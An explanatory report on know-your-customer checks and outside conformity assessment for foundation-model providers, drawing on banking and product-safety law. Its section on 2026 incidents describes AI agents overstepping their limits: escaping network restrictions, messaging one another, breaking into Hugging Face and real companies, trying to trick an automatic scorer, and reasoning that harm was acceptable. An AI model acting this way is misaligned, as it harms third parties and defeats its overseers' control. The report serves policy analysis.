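# Know-your-customer checks and third-party conformity assessment for providers of foundation models and generative AI

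## What are know-your-customer checks and third-party conformity assessment?

Companies, researchers and advocacy groups have proposed know-your-customer checks and third-party conformity assessment as controls for the makers of powerful AI models. In a know-your-customer (KYC) check, a company verifies who a customer is, judges the risk that the customer poses and monitors what the customer does afterwards. In a third-party conformity assessment, an independent body examines a product, system or organisation and decides whether it meets specified requirements. Applied to AI, KYC examines the model's users, and conformity assessment examines the model and its maker. KYC comes from banking and conformity assessment from product-safety law.

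### Foundation models and the ways people reach them

A foundation model is an AI model that is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. *Governing AI*, by Microsoft's president Brad Smith (2023), contrasts it with the older practice of building a separate, smaller model for a single task, such as translation, from many labelled examples. A foundation model learns from billions of pages of text and can then summarise a speech, search legal files or write code. The EU's legal term is "general-purpose AI model". Generative AI produces text, images, audio, video or code. It usually runs on a foundation model, though a developer can also build a generative system for one narrow purpose.

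The provider is the company that develops a model and makes it available (American laws say "developer"). Many of its customers are businesses that build products on top of the model, such as tutoring applications or customer-service tools, and offer them to others. European texts call these businesses downstream deployers.

Providers release models in two main ways. With application programming interface (API) access, the model stays on the computers of the provider or a cloud company, and the customer's software sends requests and receives the model's output. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service offered GPT-4 in this way in 2023. Because every request passes through its machines, the company hosting the model can keep records, refuse a request or close an account. It can also run a trusted-access programme, which gives vetted customers capabilities that the general public does not get. An API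 customer can still try to copy the model's abilities by collecting its outputs and training another model on them, which is called distillation.

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run without the provider. The provider then cannot see how people use the model or recall a copy. KYC depends on a continuing relationship with the customer, but the relationship with someone who downloads a model ends almost immediately. An outside assessor can still examine an open-weight model before release, much as it would any other model.

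### KYC in banking

One example of know-your-customer checks in finance is the Customer Due Diligence Rule, which the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury, issued in 2016 for banks, mutual funds and certain brokers. FinCEN's *Information on Complying with the Customer Due Diligence (CDD) Final Rule* lists four core duties. Institutions must identify and verify their customers, do the same for the people behind corporate customers, understand the purpose of each customer relationship well enough to draw up a risk profile, and monitor accounts to report suspicious transactions and keep customer information current.

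Suppose a company that imports floor tiles wants to open a bank account. The bank takes its name, address and tax number and checks them against registration papers or a database. For a private person, it would ask for a passport or driving licence. Because a company can be a front for somebody else, the bank also looks for the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls it. Under the US rule, that means any individual who owns 25 percent or more, plus one individual who controls the company. If a woman owns half of a holding company that owns 60 percent of the tile importer, she indirectly owns 30 percent of the importer, and the bank must identify her. If five partners own 20 percent each, none of them reaches the threshold, and the bank has to identify only the individual who controls the company.

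The bank also asks what the account is for and rates the risk. A high rating leads to enhanced due diligence, a deeper check in which the bank may ask where the money comes from and have a senior manager approve the account. Sanctions law separately forbids dealings with certain people and organisations, so the bank checks the names of the customer and its owners against government lists, and checks again as the lists change.

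The bank monitors the account for as long as it stays open. If the importer said it would pay two suppliers in Spain, but dozens of cash deposits start arriving from strangers, an analyst investigates. If the activity still looks suspicious, the bank reports it to FinCEN and is not allowed to tell the customer. Monitoring depends on the earlier steps, because the bank can only recognize an unusual payment if it knows what to expect from the customer.

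The law requires banks to do all this for the benefit of people outside the bank. According to FinCEN, the US rule is meant to stop criminals and terrorists from hiding behind companies and laundering their gains. The international standard, the Financial Action Task Force's Recommendations (FATF, 2012, last amended June 2026), has a slightly wider aim. It sets out measures for countries to adopt against money laundering and the financing of terrorism and of weapons of mass destruction.

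The American rules are changing as well. In February 2026 FinCEN stopped requiring banks to identify a company's owners again each time the company opened another account. On November 17 it proposed making that relief permanent. WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) welcomes the proposal, arguing that collecting the same facts repeatedly has little value and annoys customers. Checks introduced to prevent money laundering can also acquire other uses. The same proposal would confirm that banks may ask about immigration status where other risk factors warrant it. WilmerHale advises caution because Congress, state authorities or a later administration may examine banks' reasons for asking.

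FinCEN decided to permanently exempt US businesses from disclosing their true owners to the government. Sanneh (2026) reported in *Beneficial ownership regime's demise removes tool for banks* that this eliminates a database banks had hoped to use for their own checks. An AI company that copied the bank rule would also have to find ownership information without that database.

### Conformity assessment in product law

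EU law on gas cookers, for example, includes a general requirement that the burning gas must not give off harmful substances in unacceptable concentrations. This is too vague for an engineer to test, so a technical standard sets a limit for carbon monoxide and describes how to run the burner and take the sample. If a manufacturer follows the officially recognised standard, its cooker is legally presumed to meet the requirement.

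For gas appliances, the assessor must be a notified body, an independent organisation that an EU state designates to carry out conformity assessments. It studies the design documents, tests a specimen and, if satisfied, issues a certificate for that type of cooker. The manufacturer can then put the CE mark on the product. During production, a notified body either checks finished cookers or audits the factory's quality controls. Public authorities can also take cookers from the shops, test them and order a recall. These later checks are needed because the certificate is based on one specimen, while the factory makes thousands of cookers.

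The maker of an electric toaster tests it, signs a declaration and applies the CE mark without involving an outside body. This is called self-assessment, or first-party assessment. If a hotel chain sends its own engineer to inspect the toasters before ordering five hundred, the assessment is second-party because the buyer does it. In a third-party assessment, the assessor is independent of both the maker and the buyer.

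Someone must also check that assessors are competent and impartial. In the EU, each member state has a national accreditation body, such as DAkkS in Germany, that does this for laboratories and certifiers. A state normally relies on that accreditation when it designates a notified body, and it can later withdraw the designation.

For AI, the standard is the least settled part of this chain. Several developers have written safety frameworks, which set out how the company assesses and limits severe risks (several US texts say "frontier AI framework"). In a compliance audit, an outsider checks whether a developer does what the law or its own framework says. A company might pass such an audit by fully following a weak framework. It is much harder to do an adequacy assessment, in which the outsider judges whether the developer's measures are good enough to keep the risk acceptable. Some American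 proposals would give such work to independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that government licenses or designates to assess AI developers or systems.

### How both ideas reached AI in 2023

Microsoft published Smith's blueprint on May 25, 2023. Smith borrowed banking's know-your-customer principle, which he described as the duty to verify customers' identities, establish risk profiles and monitor transactions, and expanded it into "KY3C": know your cloud, your customers and your content. Knowing the cloud meant that developers would run powerful models only in licensed data centres. Knowing the customer meant that, for sensitive uses, the company dealing directly with the customer would have to know who was using the model. That company might be the model's developer, the maker of an application or the cloud operator, and Smith conceded that who should collect and keep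 the data needed more thought. Knowing the content, which had little to do with banking, meant labelling video or audio that an AI model had produced.

The blueprint also called for a government licence for the most capable models, with advance notice of large training runs and testing by internal and external experts before release. This resembles conformity assessment, except that a new public agency would decide instead of an independent certifier. That July, Microsoft (2023) promised in a list of voluntary commitments to support both a licensing regime and an expanded form of KYC. Microsoft had a stake in these rules, since it ran the supercomputer on which OpenAI had developed GPT-4 and would itself have needed a licence.

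Other proposals that year asked only cloud companies to run the checks. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI, 2023) called for KYC by companies that rent out very large amounts of computing power for AI development, and *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) urged the US government to require it. The customers in these schemes are companies training models, and the concern is that they might do so undetected. The cloud company would not notice a person asking a finished model for help with a weapon.

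During the negotiations over the EU's AI Act, campaigners asked for both duties at once. The European Commission had proposed the law in April 2021, and by the summer of 2023 it was settling the final text with the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states. Brakel and Uuk (2023) wrote *FLI Position Paper* for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology. They drafted a new paragraph, Article 28b.5, requiring providers to carry out KYC checks "throughout the system's life cycle". A provider would record what each downstream deployer intended to do with the system and how it planned to modify it, then check regularly whether the deployer was using it as declared. If it found a risk, the provider would ask the deployer to change course, or restrict or withdraw access.

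Like the bank rule, the draft paragraph includes a risk profile and monitoring, but it does not mention proof of identity, beneficial owners or reports to an authority. It is aimed at businesses with a declared purpose and hardly addresses malicious individuals with ordinary accounts. Brakel and Uuk thought the burden would be light because the checks would probably cover only a select number of customers. They support this by citing a response to a British review of computing power. A cloud company may well have few customers who rent computing power on a large scale, but that does not mean a model provider has few customers who need checking.

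Brakel and Uuk also wanted third-party assessment. The Council's draft already provided for conformity assessment of general-purpose systems, but by "internal control", meaning that providers would assess their own systems. Brakel and Uuk wanted a notified body to examine the provider's quality management and technical documentation, and accredited auditors to test for dangerous capabilities and possible use in weapons before anyone could deploy the system.

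The Ada Lovelace Institute's *An EU AI Act that works for people and society* (2023) made a similar case that autumn. It compared foundation models with the riskiest class of medical devices and argued that, before wide distribution, developers should have to prove safety to notified bodies with full access to the model and its data. It said that self-assessment and contracted auditing had consistently proved inferior to accredited third-party or government audits. (It calls contracted auditing "second-party", a term that product law reserves for the buyer.) The evidence it cites comes from other industries, and consists of a review of research on financial auditors and a study of how competition for customers corrupts business, based on garages that tested car exhausts. The garages were outside testers chosen and paid by motorists, much as notified bodies are commonly chosen and paid by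 manufacturers, so the study also raises doubts about the institute's own remedy.

Another objection was that product law assumes a product has a known use. A cooker is used for cooking, so a standard can set out what safe cooking involves. The Ada Lovelace Institute itself accepted that foundation models do not fit this pattern, and argued that assessment should therefore continue after release. *A law for foundation models*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, went further and concluded that the product-safety approach could not apply to the models, which it called "undefined and mouldable digital plasticine".

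Industry was divided. Stanford CRFM (2023), a university research centre on foundation models, reported in December that some developers opposed a regime with a stricter tier for certain models, while an alliance of small and medium-sized European firms wanted requirements on foundation models. Small firms had a clear interest in such requirements, since duties that the provider escaped might otherwise fall on those who built on its model. On November 7, the Spanish presidency of the Council proposed a compromise that moved away from certification. According to Akin Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023), it would have let the Commission demand access to a model and investigate, and would have provided for adversarial evaluations of "high-impact" models, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The AI Act as adopted in 2024 placed other duties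 on providers of general-purpose models, but did not require them to follow the KYC paragraph or obtain a notified body's certificate.

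## Which harms are the two measures meant to reduce?

Some harms come from customers who use a model to attack, defraud or humiliate somebody, or to copy the model itself. Others come from the provider, which may release a model with weak safeguards, misdescribe its safety, secure its weights (the trained parameters) poorly or lose control of what the model does. KYC addresses only the harms caused by customers, whereas an outside assessment of the provider can address both kinds, because poor safeguards make it easier for malicious customers to do harm.

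### Harms that begin with a customer

To carry out a cyberattack with a hosted model, an attacker first opens an account or buys access to someone else's. They ask the model to write malicious software, or connect it to a program that lets it search for weak points and try them one after another. If the model complies, the attacker uses the result against a victim. A KYC check could stop the attacker at the account stage, especially if the provider has banned the same person before, and monitoring could catch the requests. An outside assessor could find out before release how easily a user can get the model to do such work.

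Providers already catch some of these people. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) examines 832 accounts that the company, which makes the Claude models, banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), 67.3 percent of them had used AI to write malware. These accounts are only a subset of the attackers Anthropic noticed. The figures don't show how many others it missed, or whether an identity check at sign-up would have kept any of the 832 out.

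The number of attacks seems to have risen only recently. In late September, Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that nobody had yet observed a rise in attacks comparable to the record rate at which software makers were issuing fixes. On November 24 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. Martin (2026) wrote in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that attackers were combining automated hacking programs designed to test defences with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

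A provider that checks its customers and watches for resale can close the accounts that resellers depend on, but KYC can't stop someone running an open-weight model, who needs no account. The value of KYC against hacking therefore depends heavily on how the attacks divide between these two sources, and Martin gives no figures for that. The NCSC also said that none of the weaknesses involved were new and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen, so for now potential victims can probably do more about these attacks than model providers can.

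That may change as models improve. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that on December 1 the NCSC described "a significant step up in cyber capability" after two models solved the hardest hacking test built by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The case for limiting such capabilities to vetted customers grows stronger as models become able to do more for attackers.

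Fraud requires a much less capable model. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes networks, probably based in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria, that used ChatGPT to write scripts, impersonate people, translate and keep victims talking. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a network that posed as a dating agency to young men in Indonesia, using both manually typed prompts and an automated chatbot. Few of the requests in such a scheme would look criminal, because a man writing to his girlfriend might also ask for an affectionate message to be translated into Indonesian. An assessor who tests whether the model refuses harmful requests will therefore learn little about fraud. KYC is more useful here, because the provider may find that thirty accounts share one payment card or that the dating agency does not exist.

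It is less clear how much fraud this would prevent. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, including scams, hacking and covert political influence, and that they mostly used AI to speed up old methods. Political operations raise much the same problem. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that invented American and Chinese-immigrant personas to encourage an influencer's criticism of the United States, and that asked ChatGPT for code to automate their logins. A network that loses its account can carry on more slowly without AI, or may move to another provider unless providers share what they know. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that such groups may already use different models at different points in their work.

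A biological or chemical attack could kill a great many people, so preventing even one matters. An attacker who lacks the knowledge might ask a model for the missing steps, then obtain materials, make the agent and release it. The provider can intervene only while the attacker is asking. Banning a swindler in the second week still protects later victims, but banning a would-be poisoner after the model has explained the missing step may be too late. This is a reason for the model to refuse such questions from the general public, and for the provider to offer a trusted-access programme to customers such as vaccine laboratories after enhanced due diligence. KYC therefore allows strict refusals with less disruption to legitimate research. KYC alone would do little to prevent an attack, since a person planning a first crime may have a genuine passport and a clean record. An outside assessor can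 measure how much help the model gives with its safeguards off, and how hard those safeguards are to bypass.

People often make abusive synthetic images without planning to. A teenager might upload a classmate's photograph, ask an image generator to undress her and send the result round the school. Checking his identity would probably reveal nothing suspicious, though it might deter him if he knew that the police could trace the image to his name. A filter that blocks the request matters more here than the identity check, and an assessor can test it before release by trying many prompts and uploads.

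The most detailed figures a provider has published on harm by customers concern distillation through false accounts. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of training their own models on Claude's answers, collected through approximately 24,000 fraudulent accounts and over 16 million exchanges. It attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic did not offer commercial access in China, so the developers went through resellers. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the developers' prompts with requests from unrelated customers.

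Verifying every account holder would have made the 24,000 false accounts more expensive to create. After the discovery, Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that the fraudsters had used most. But it had found the campaigns by monitoring traffic. The 16 million exchanges averaged about 700 per account, which a busy programmer might also reach. The campaigns were detectable because hundreds of accounts sent near-identical prompts, and some shared payment methods and timing. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, and when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

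All these figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the three developers and already favoured the chip export controls that it says the findings support. It also argues that a copied model is unlikely to keep safeguards such as those against helping to make biological weapons. That is a danger to the public, but distillation harms Anthropic first. Banks need a legal duty to carry out KYC because the benefit goes largely to outsiders, whereas an AI company has a commercial reason to look for distillation even without a legal duty.

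### Harms that begin with the provider

A provider that rushes may release a model that refuses a dangerous request but answers it when the user rephrases it. A customer who has passed every identity check can then get dangerous help. An outside assessor can try to break the safeguards before release and ask the provider to fix any weaknesses, but someone must first decide how resistant the safeguards need to be.

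Inaccurate safety claims cause harm when others act on them. Suppose a provider tests its model too briefly or with too few attempts, then announces that the model gives no useful help with hacking. A hospital might then connect the model to its computers, or a government might decide that no rule is needed. Outsiders who see only the announcement cannot notice the mistake, so an assessor needs the test records and the chance to repeat some tests. A provider can make an inaccurate claim without lying, for example by searching its own records badly, as Anthropic did in 2026.

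Poor security can let a thief copy a model's weights and run the model on private computers, without an account or the provider's monitoring. KYC checks do little to stop an intruder or a dishonest employee. An outside security team can attempt a break-in beforehand and report the weak points, but neither measure can recover a stolen copy.

Models can also cause harm by acting outside their instructions. Providers now let models work as agents, which run programs and take many steps without asking a person. While pursuing an assigned task, an agent may take a damaging step that nobody requested, such as entering a stranger's computer system. Several companies' models did this in 2026.

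### Models that entered outside systems in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models, including a research model it did not intend to release. It had tried to block their access to the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got online through a shared internal service, used that service to leave messages for one another, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. No person directed them to do this. By July 31, OpenAI had found more affected organisations and services than it first reported, according to ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026).

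Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not know its agents had breached Hugging Face until a week later. In late May, an internal team had already seen an agent using an improvised message board, and some forbidden internet access. The leaders who dealt with a related security incident on July 5 did not understand what this meant, and OpenAI restarted the tests.

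The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, which it describes in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The models were doing "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Anthropic told them in the prompt that they had no internet access, but the test environment of Irregular, an outside evaluation company, was connected to it.

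- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. It reached a database with several hundred rows of live data, and carried on even after its written reasoning had identified the system as real.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped software package on a public registry, where 15 real systems downloaded and ran it in about an hour. Its reasoning had noted that this would be unacceptable on the real internet, and then concluded that the internet was simulated.
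- An unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it found evidence that the company was real.

Anthropic reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything. Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026) reported that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May, also in a test that Irregular ran, and that Irregular's problems had led to similar breaches with Meta's models. Gemini guessed passwords in one case and used credentials from a public repository in the other two. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) adds Google's statement that no damage resulted and that the model stopped once it determined that the systems were real.

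In its own tests, AISI deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, which was its normal practice at the time. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions that went beyond the scope of the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

KYC could not have prevented any of this, because the people running the tests were staff, contractors and officials with a legitimate purpose. They had switched off the usual safeguards to measure what the models could do.

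Whether an outside assessment could have helped depends on the case. In the Irregular tests, an outside evaluator had built the faulty environment. Anthropic listed precautions that either company could have taken, such as checking every route to the internet beforehand and watching the logs during the tests. Sabin's source said that the AI companies and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. An inspection of the testing facility, like the accreditation of a product-testing laboratory, might have caught this, but sending the model to another evaluator with the same faults would not have. The AISI case suggests that a public body can also misjudge the risk. A law that requires more outside testing of dangerous abilities will also create more occasions for such accidents, unless it sets rules for the tests themselves.

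The case for outside assessment is stronger in the OpenAI incident. Agents first reached the internet on May 26, about six weeks before they broke into Hugging Face, so an auditor who examined the logs in June could have found evidence before the attack began. But the auditor would have needed authority over internal research, because assessment under product law normally comes before a sale and OpenAI had no plan to sell this model. A yearly visit would probably have missed the problem, since less than ten weeks passed between the agents' first message on May 12 and OpenAI's alert on July 19. The agents also exploited previously unknown flaws, which an auditor's checklist could hardly have included. Testing whether OpenAI's monitoring would detect a misbehaving agent seems more promising.

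After the attack, OpenAI asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate, and gave them about 1,300 transcripts. Forlini reported that they identified 1,200 agents that had exchanged 70,000 messages, and that 700 of those agents joined the attack. METR and Redwood found that the agents could already produce the test's answers and were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it, whereas press accounts had described the attack as a search for the answers. OpenAI had limited the investigation to July 7–13, so it did not cover the warnings in May or the slow response afterwards.

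While gathering transcripts in August for an outside review by METR, Anthropic discovered a set that its first search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) then describes a search of roughly 481 million transcripts that found no further case of similar severity. The company's explanation also changed. On July 30 it called the first three incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, meaning how well their conduct matches what people intend. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed those incidents and the AISI case to poor operational security and to two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm for a narrow task. Google did not regard its own, similar incidents as misalignment.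 Companies may reach different answers when they classify their own accidents, which is a fair argument for letting someone else examine the records.

### Where each measure could break the chain

| Harm | Chain of events | Where KYC could break it | Where outside assessment could break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Account, then malware or automated hacking, then a victim | At sign-up, or when monitoring detects hostile use | Before release, by testing refusals and hacking ability |
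| Biological or chemical weapon | Questions, then materials, production and release | By limiting sensitive answers to vetted customers | Before release, by testing dangerous knowledge and safeguards |
| Fraud | Many accounts, then scripts and translations, then payment by victims | By linking accounts and checking false businesses | Weakly, by testing the provider's monitoring |
| Abusive synthetic images | Upload of a photograph, then generation, then circulation | By deterring or tracing the user | Before release, by testing the image filter |
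| Distillation | False accounts, then mass prompting, then training of a copy | At sign-up, or by detecting coordinated accounts | Weakly, by testing the provider's monitoring |
| Weak safeguards | Hasty release, then dangerous help to users | Partly, by keeping some dangerous users out | Before release, by trying to defeat the safeguards |
| Inaccurate safety claims | Poor test or search, then a false assurance, then reliance on it | Nowhere | By checking records and repeating tests |
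| Theft of weights | Break-in or insider, then a copy outside the provider's control | Hardly anywhere | Before the theft, by testing security |
| Model acting outside instructions | Assigned task, then an unrequested step, then damage to a third party | Nowhere if no malicious customer is involved | By inspecting isolation and monitoring, including for internal models |
| Misuse of a released open-weight model | Download, then removal of safeguards, then private use | Nowhere | Only before the original release |

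### Harms beyond both measures

The two measures do least to reduce harms from open-weight models already in circulation. An assessor could have examined such a model before release and advised the provider to hold it back. After release, people can retrain their copies to stop refusing requests and share the altered versions. If an assessor later discovers that the model gives dangerous help with a toxin, the provider can take down its own download page but cannot fix the copies people already have.

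This also limits what KYC can achieve for hosted models. A hacker whom one company turns away can use an open-weight model instead, and the NCSC's warning suggests that some attackers already do. KYC is still useful as long as the best hosted models can do dangerous things that open ones cannot. But OpenAI wrote in August that many other companies' models, including open-source ones, would soon match the abilities its agents had shown in July.

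Neither measure constrains a government that trains its own model for military hacking, or a developer in a country that imposes no such duties. A provider also cannot undo distillation once the rival has finished training. Even if Anthropic closes all 24,000 accounts, the rival keeps what its model has learned from the answers.

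## What would a know-your-customer duty require of a model provider?

As of December 2026, no enacted US or EU law requires model providers to run KYC checks on their customers. American providers must obey sanctions law like any other American company, and some voluntarily vet customers before giving them access to the most dangerous capabilities. To create a full KYC duty, lawmakers would have to draw on the bank rules and on proposals by AI companies and researchers.

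Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes an access review for models with dual-use capabilities, meaning abilities that serve both harmless and harmful ends. The developer would write a policy on which uses deserve access, then check each applicant's identity and trustworthiness. For the identity check, the paper cites American banking law, which requires a bank to form a "reasonable belief" that it knows each customer's true identity.

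Suppose a twelve-person firm in Denver tests hospital software for security flaws and buys access to a model through a reseller. The model will explain a flaw in general terms, but it refuses to search a whole program for flaws and write working attacks to prove they are real. The firm asks for access to these capabilities.

### Establishing who the customer is

The law first has to define the customer. Suppose a firm buys access to a model through a reseller, and the firm's employees write the prompts. If the customer is whoever pays the provider, the provider will check the reseller and may never hear of the firm. The law therefore has to require checks on the organisation that decides what the model works on, which here is the firm.

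Someone then collects the firm's legal name, registration number and address, and the names of the employees who will use the model. They verify these details by looking the firm up in the company register and comparing a director's passport photo with the director's face. The reseller can do most of this because it already bills the firm, but the provider must decide whether to accept the reseller's word or ask for the documents. The application would end here if the registration number belonged to a dissolved company. These checks mainly make it harder for someone the provider has banned to return under another name.

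The two founders each own 40 percent of the firm, and an investment company owns the remaining 20 percent. Under the American bank threshold of 25 percent, the provider would identify the founders as beneficial owners and ignore the investment company. Ownership probably matters less here than in banking, because laundered money ends up with the owner, whereas anyone with a login can use a model. A foreign intelligence service could get access by recruiting one employee, without buying a quarter of the firm. Checking the twelve employees may therefore be more useful than examining who owns the firm. The owners still matter for sanctions, because US blocking sanctions extend to companies in which sanctioned people own at least half.

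The provider next compares the firm, its owners and its employees with government lists and with its own record of banned users. It must refuse access if it confirms a match with a person under blocking sanctions, though it should compare dates of birth before rejecting somebody with a common name. Other lists are less restrictive. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, points out that the US Commerce Department does not treat API access as an item under its export controls. A company on the department's Entity List, a trade blacklist, may therefore still be able to buy access lawfully.

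Government lists can also be out of date. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the administration had delayed new Entity List entries since October. More than 100 companies that officials had already approved for listing, including DeepSeek, were still missing from the list.

### Deciding what the customer may do

The firm says its purpose is to test hospitals' software with their permission. This answer matters more than the passport, because the same request can be a lawful test or the start of a crime, depending on whether the hospital agreed. The provider might ask for a contract naming the systems to be tested and for examples of flaws the firm has reported to software makers. It could also call one of the hospitals, using a number it found itself. The provider can judge the purpose better than the reseller can, because it knows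 what the model can do. If the firm cannot name a client, or the hospital has never heard of the firm, the provider should refuse.

The provider then assigns a risk tier. According to *AI Application in Anti-Money Laundering for Sustainable and Transparent Financial Systems* (2025), banks traditionally based this rating on facts collected at the start, such as nationality and occupation, and often left it unchanged until someone updated it by hand. A model provider that did the same would miss later changes in a firm's ownership or work. Nothing about the Denver firm looks suspicious, but the ability it wants puts it in the highest tier, so the provider carries out enhanced due diligence. That should include checking the firm's security, since a thief who took over its account would get the same access.

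An honest small firm can do badly at this stage because it has no compliance department and few public records, and a provider with limited staff may prefer to vet well-known organisations. Lau and colleagues reported that in June 2026, after export controls had led Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos 5 model, the government first allowed the company to restore access to roughly 100 vetted companies, federal agencies and national laboratories. *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, similarly describes an Anthropic programme for major technology companies, security vendors and maintainers of critical software, and a broader OpenAI programme for vetted defenders. If attackers can use other models, leaving out small defenders also weakens security.

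The provider can grant partial access. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) suggests classifiers, automatic filters that recognise dual-use hacking requests and let them through only for authorised researchers. Finer tiers could reflect how likely misuse is and how much damage it would do. The paper also suggests research into restricting a general model to particular defensive functions. The provider could let the Denver firm search for flaws in any code it uploads, but allow working attacks only against the systems named in its contracts, and only while each contract lasts. It could also forbid the firm to fine-tune the model (train it further), because this can weaken the model's safeguards.

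### After access begins

The provider now monitors whether the firm's use fits its stated purpose. If the firm said it tests hospitals in Colorado, but its account is then used to probe a power company in Poland, an analyst should ask why. CNAS divides the available signals into what users request, who they are, where the traffic comes from and how the account behaves over time. The last three would be familiar to a bank.

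In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) points out that requests to a finished model are small, very numerous and often written by other programs. A provider therefore needs software to pick out the few accounts that a person will examine. Ansari also notes that monitoring individual requests intrudes on users' privacy in a way that monitoring training runs does not.

The provider keeps the identity documents, the reasons for its decision and some record of use, so that it can trace an attack or justify a refusal later. Storing these records creates a risk. TechRadar's *The waitlist is not the control* warns organisations that prompts to a security model may contain details of their systems' architecture, and that logs may reveal the names of machines and customers. The Denver firm's logs could list unrepaired flaws in hospital software, which a thief would want more than the firm's tax number.

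While it investigates, the provider can withdraw a customer's access to the attack-writing ability and leave the ordinary account open, unless the danger is immediate. If the analyst finds evidence of a crime, the provider reports it to an authority and suspends access. Google DeepMind's paper also proposes penalties for customers who try to evade monitoring or let unauthorised people use a registered account.

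The four core duties of the American bank rule do not include an appeal, but an AI law would need one. Perhaps a Colorado hospital had hired the firm to test the Polish company, one of its suppliers. The firm could lose that contract if it were suspended during the test, so an employee who did not make the decision to suspend it should review the evidence within a few days. Such appeals would be difficult if the law also copied the rule that bars banks from telling customers about reports, because the firm could not answer an accusation it had not heard.

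### What lawmakers would have to choose

A duty limited to businesses would be cheaper and would spare most people from having to show a passport, but it would miss hackers and swindlers who use ordinary personal accounts. Checking every consumer would reach more of them, but it would reduce privacy and lead to some people being wrongly refused. A sensible middle course is to check only businesses and individuals that want a restricted capability. Providers would still have to catch fraud mainly by linking suspicious accounts.

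Regulators would also have to choose which models the duty covers. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, and a US executive order, since revoked, used 10<sup>26</sup> for its reporting rule. Ansari objects that neither rule addresses the computation a model uses after training. An ability that would otherwise take 10<sup>26</sup> training operations may need only 10<sup>24</sup> if the model makes many attempts or reasons for longer.

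Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act, a 2026 bill on government access to models, defines the models it covers by capability instead. According to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), it covers any model that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance on tasks that pose serious risks to national security, the economy or public safety. A board based at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would develop the tests. A KYC law could borrow this definition and require checks only for access to the dangerous abilities, so someone using the same model to translate letters would not be checked. The drawback is that the list of restricted abilities would change with the tests, which would create uncertainty.

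The law must also specify what providers report and to whom. American laws on frontier AI already require reports of safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour deadline, and California's S.B. 53 sets deadlines that depend on severity, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. A customer who merely looks suspicious would not normally trigger such a report. There is also no AI equivalent of FinCEN to receive millions of reports about customers. A provider that faces a fine for missing a report, and no penalty for a needless one, will send too many. It would be better to require reports only of credible attempts at serious harm, such as an attack on a hospital, and to leave refused applications in the provider's own files.

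American banks keep a customer's identifying information for five years after the account closes. The same period would be reasonable for the Denver firm's registration papers, but hard to justify for every prompt its employees wrote. A lawmaker could set a much shorter period for prompts, with an exception for those that are part of an investigation.

### Sharing lists of banned users

A banned user can try another provider, so companies would like to warn one another. CNAS identifies two legal obstacles to this in the United States. Antitrust law makes coordination between competitors risky, and the Stored Communications Act restricts what providers may disclose about customers. The Act has an exception for providers protecting their own rights or property, but it is unclear whether this covers an industry-wide exchange. CNAS asks the government to confirm that companies may share account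 indicators, network origins and hashed prompts. A hash is a fixed string of characters computed from a text, so two providers with the same hash know they received the same prompt without showing it to each other.

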